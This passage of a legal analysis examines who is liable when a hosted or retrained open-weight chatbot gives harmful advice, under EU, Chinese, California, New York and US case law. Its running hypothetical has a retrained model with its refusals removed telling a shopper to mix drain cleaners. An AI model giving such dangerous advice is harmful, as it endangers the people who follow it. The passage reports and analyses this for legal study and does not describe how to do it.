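The AI Act sets duties and fines but doesn't give an injured person compensation. The shopper would seek that under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products.

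Under the new directive, software is a product whether the customer downloads it or reaches it over a network, so a hosted model can qualify. The shopper would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that anyone had been careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect.

Several companies could be liable. According to DataGuidance, the directive treats a business as a manufacturer if it makes a product or presents itself as the maker by putting its name on the product. This could cover the shop, whose logo is on the assistant, and abliteration.ai, which sells GLM-5.3 under a name of its own. The maker of a defective component can also be liable. When more than one company is liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the liability caps in their contracts don't limit that claim.

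Retraining matters much more under the directive than under the AI Act. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, becomes the manufacturer. Where product safety law doesn't define a substantial modification, a change counts as one under the directive if it affects the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and if it creates or increases a hazard. The amount of computing is irrelevant, and the Commission states in its guidelines that they don't apply to liability law.

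The host whose retrained R1 gave the drain-cleaner advice could be thousands of times below the one-third threshold and still count as the manufacturer of a defective product. DeepSeek could argue that it had no control over the change. The host could escape liability if the defect was in a part of the product that it hadn't affected, so comparing the original model's answers with the retrained model's would provide important evidence.

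A substantially modified product counts as newly supplied when the modification happens. If a host retrains R1 in 2027, the new directive would apply to the host's version, even though DeepSeek released the original in January 2025.

Consumers can't see a host's weights or prompts, which would normally make a defect very hard to prove. The directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence in a plausible case, and presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect or its link to the harm when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A host that kept no record of what it was serving might struggle to rebut these presumptions.

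Open weights raise a further difficulty because the directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who posts a modified model for fun is probably exempt. DeepSeek gives R1 away but sells access to the same model, and a court would have to decide whether the free release is part of that business. A company that builds free software into a commercial product can still be liable for the software's defects.

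Even a host that does not modify the model may be liable. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer, meaning whoever places the foreign product on the EU market. It is an open question whether a European host that downloads weights from China and sells access to them counts as an importer.

The companies' best defence may be that bad advice is information, not a faulty product. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the error was in the advice, not the physical newspaper.

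That case, *Krone-Verlag*, was about the 1985 directive and a printed page. A shopper could reply that the assistant is software, that its function is to produce answers, and that the retraining made it perform that function dangerously. This seems the better view, since the answers come from the same weights that make the model a product. But no court has applied the new directive to a chatbot, and it doesn't take effect for a few more days.

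### China regulates the public service

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers it as a service to the public in mainland China. Their definition of a service provider includes companies that offer access through an API. Such a company has the same basic duties whether or not it trained the model, so a Chinese host running R1 for the public is in much the same position as DeepSeek running its own app.

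The provider is responsible for what the service generates, as the producer of online content would be. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against customers who use the service illegally. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and a filing with the government.

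A 2024 technical document from China's standards committee required a service to refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. These targets apply to the finished service, so the provider can meet them through training, a filter or both. Neither the EU nor the US requires anything similar of a text model.

China's rules divide responsibility much more clearly than Europe's, and they would suit the drain-cleaner case well. But they also forbid content that threatens state power or national unity, so a host in China must prevent some political answers as well as dangerous ones. The clause on local laws in DeepSeek's filter makes sense for a company with these duties.

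A developer that only publishes weights, without offering a public service in China, is largely outside the Interim Measures. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) contrasts China's well-developed rules for services hosted at home with the continued release of open-weight models. Webster argues that the government could stop those releases and hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against control. The legal duties apply only to the Chinese service, but the weights that a host in Texas downloads still reflect some of the political training done to satisfy the authorities.

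### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The best-known American AI safety laws are about catastrophes, and their coverage also depends on computing power. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training R1 took about a thirtieth of that. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a plan for managing risks such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

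SB 53's provisions on modified models mainly cover models that a developer modifies itself. Later fine-tuning counts toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer can't stay under it by splitting the work into stages. A developer must also publish a new report before it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the law's threshold. If Meta published a frontier model tomorrow and an outside host removed its refusals for a few thousand dollars, only Meta would have duties under the law. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fines, so the law wouldn't directly help an injured customer.

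New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed also covered *distilled* models, trained on a frontier model's output at a cost of more than $5 million. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law close to California's SB 53. RAISE gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. Neither law requires a host to report an incident on its own service, though the host would often be the first to know.

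A shorter California law, AB 316, may matter more to hosts. Since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new right to sue, and the defendant can still dispute whether its conduct caused the injury. But the law applies equally to those who modify a system and those who develop it, and it sets no minimum amount of computing power.

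### Can an injured American sue the host?

An American shopper would probably rely on ordinary state law, claiming that the assistant was a defective product or that a company was negligent. The first obstacle is that a chatbot may not count as a product, and strict liability for defects generally doesn't apply to services or ideas.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the makers of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge was also not prepared at that stage to treat the app's output as protected speech.

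The judge also let the mother sue Google, which she accused of supplying a component and helping to build it into the app. A plaintiff could use this theory against the developer of an open-weight model or against a host. It would be harder to prove against a developer that posted its weights and had no contact with the app's maker. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

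The parents of another teenager made similar claims about ChatGPT's design in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025. OpenAI trains and serves the model behind ChatGPT. Neither case involves one company running another company's model weights.

For a retrained model, courts might draw on cases about altered machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court decided in 1980 that the manufacturer wasn't liable for a design that someone else had substantially altered. If a host removed the refusals from a DeepSeek or Z.ai model, the developer could argue that the host is like that factory.

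The comparison has limits. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about foreseeable changes to its product. In that case, someone had removed the guard from a meat grinder. A developer that publishes weights knows that people will remove the model's refusals, often within days. A warning in the model card might be enough, though the shopper will never see it.

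Companies may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that prevents online services from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Because of this law, people generally can't sue a forum over a user's post. The protection doesn't cover a company that is itself "responsible, in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

No third party wrote the sentence telling the shopper to mix the drain cleaners, although a company could argue that a chatbot only rearranges text from its training data and the user's prompt. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated text, but the court didn't decide the question. The ruling in *Garcia* doesn't settle it either, because Character Technologies didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked the judge to dismiss the case.

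A router that passes on an answer unchanged looks most like the intermediaries that Section 230 was meant to protect. A host looks much more like a creator of the answer, because it runs the software that produces each word and may have retrained the model or written part of its prompt. A shop whose prompt discourages safety warnings has arguably helped to develop the answer too.

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held a deployer responsible, ordering Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It did not need to establish which model the chatbot used or who ran it, because the passenger had dealt only with the airline.

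For hosts, the hardest undecided question may be whether they are liable for safeguards they leave out. Someone injured by an unfiltered copy of R1 could argue that a careful host would have followed DeepSeek's advice to build a filter. The host would reply that the licence didn't require a filter, that many competitors don't run one, and that the shop was free to add its own. A court would then have to decide what a reasonable host does without an agreed industry standard to refer to.
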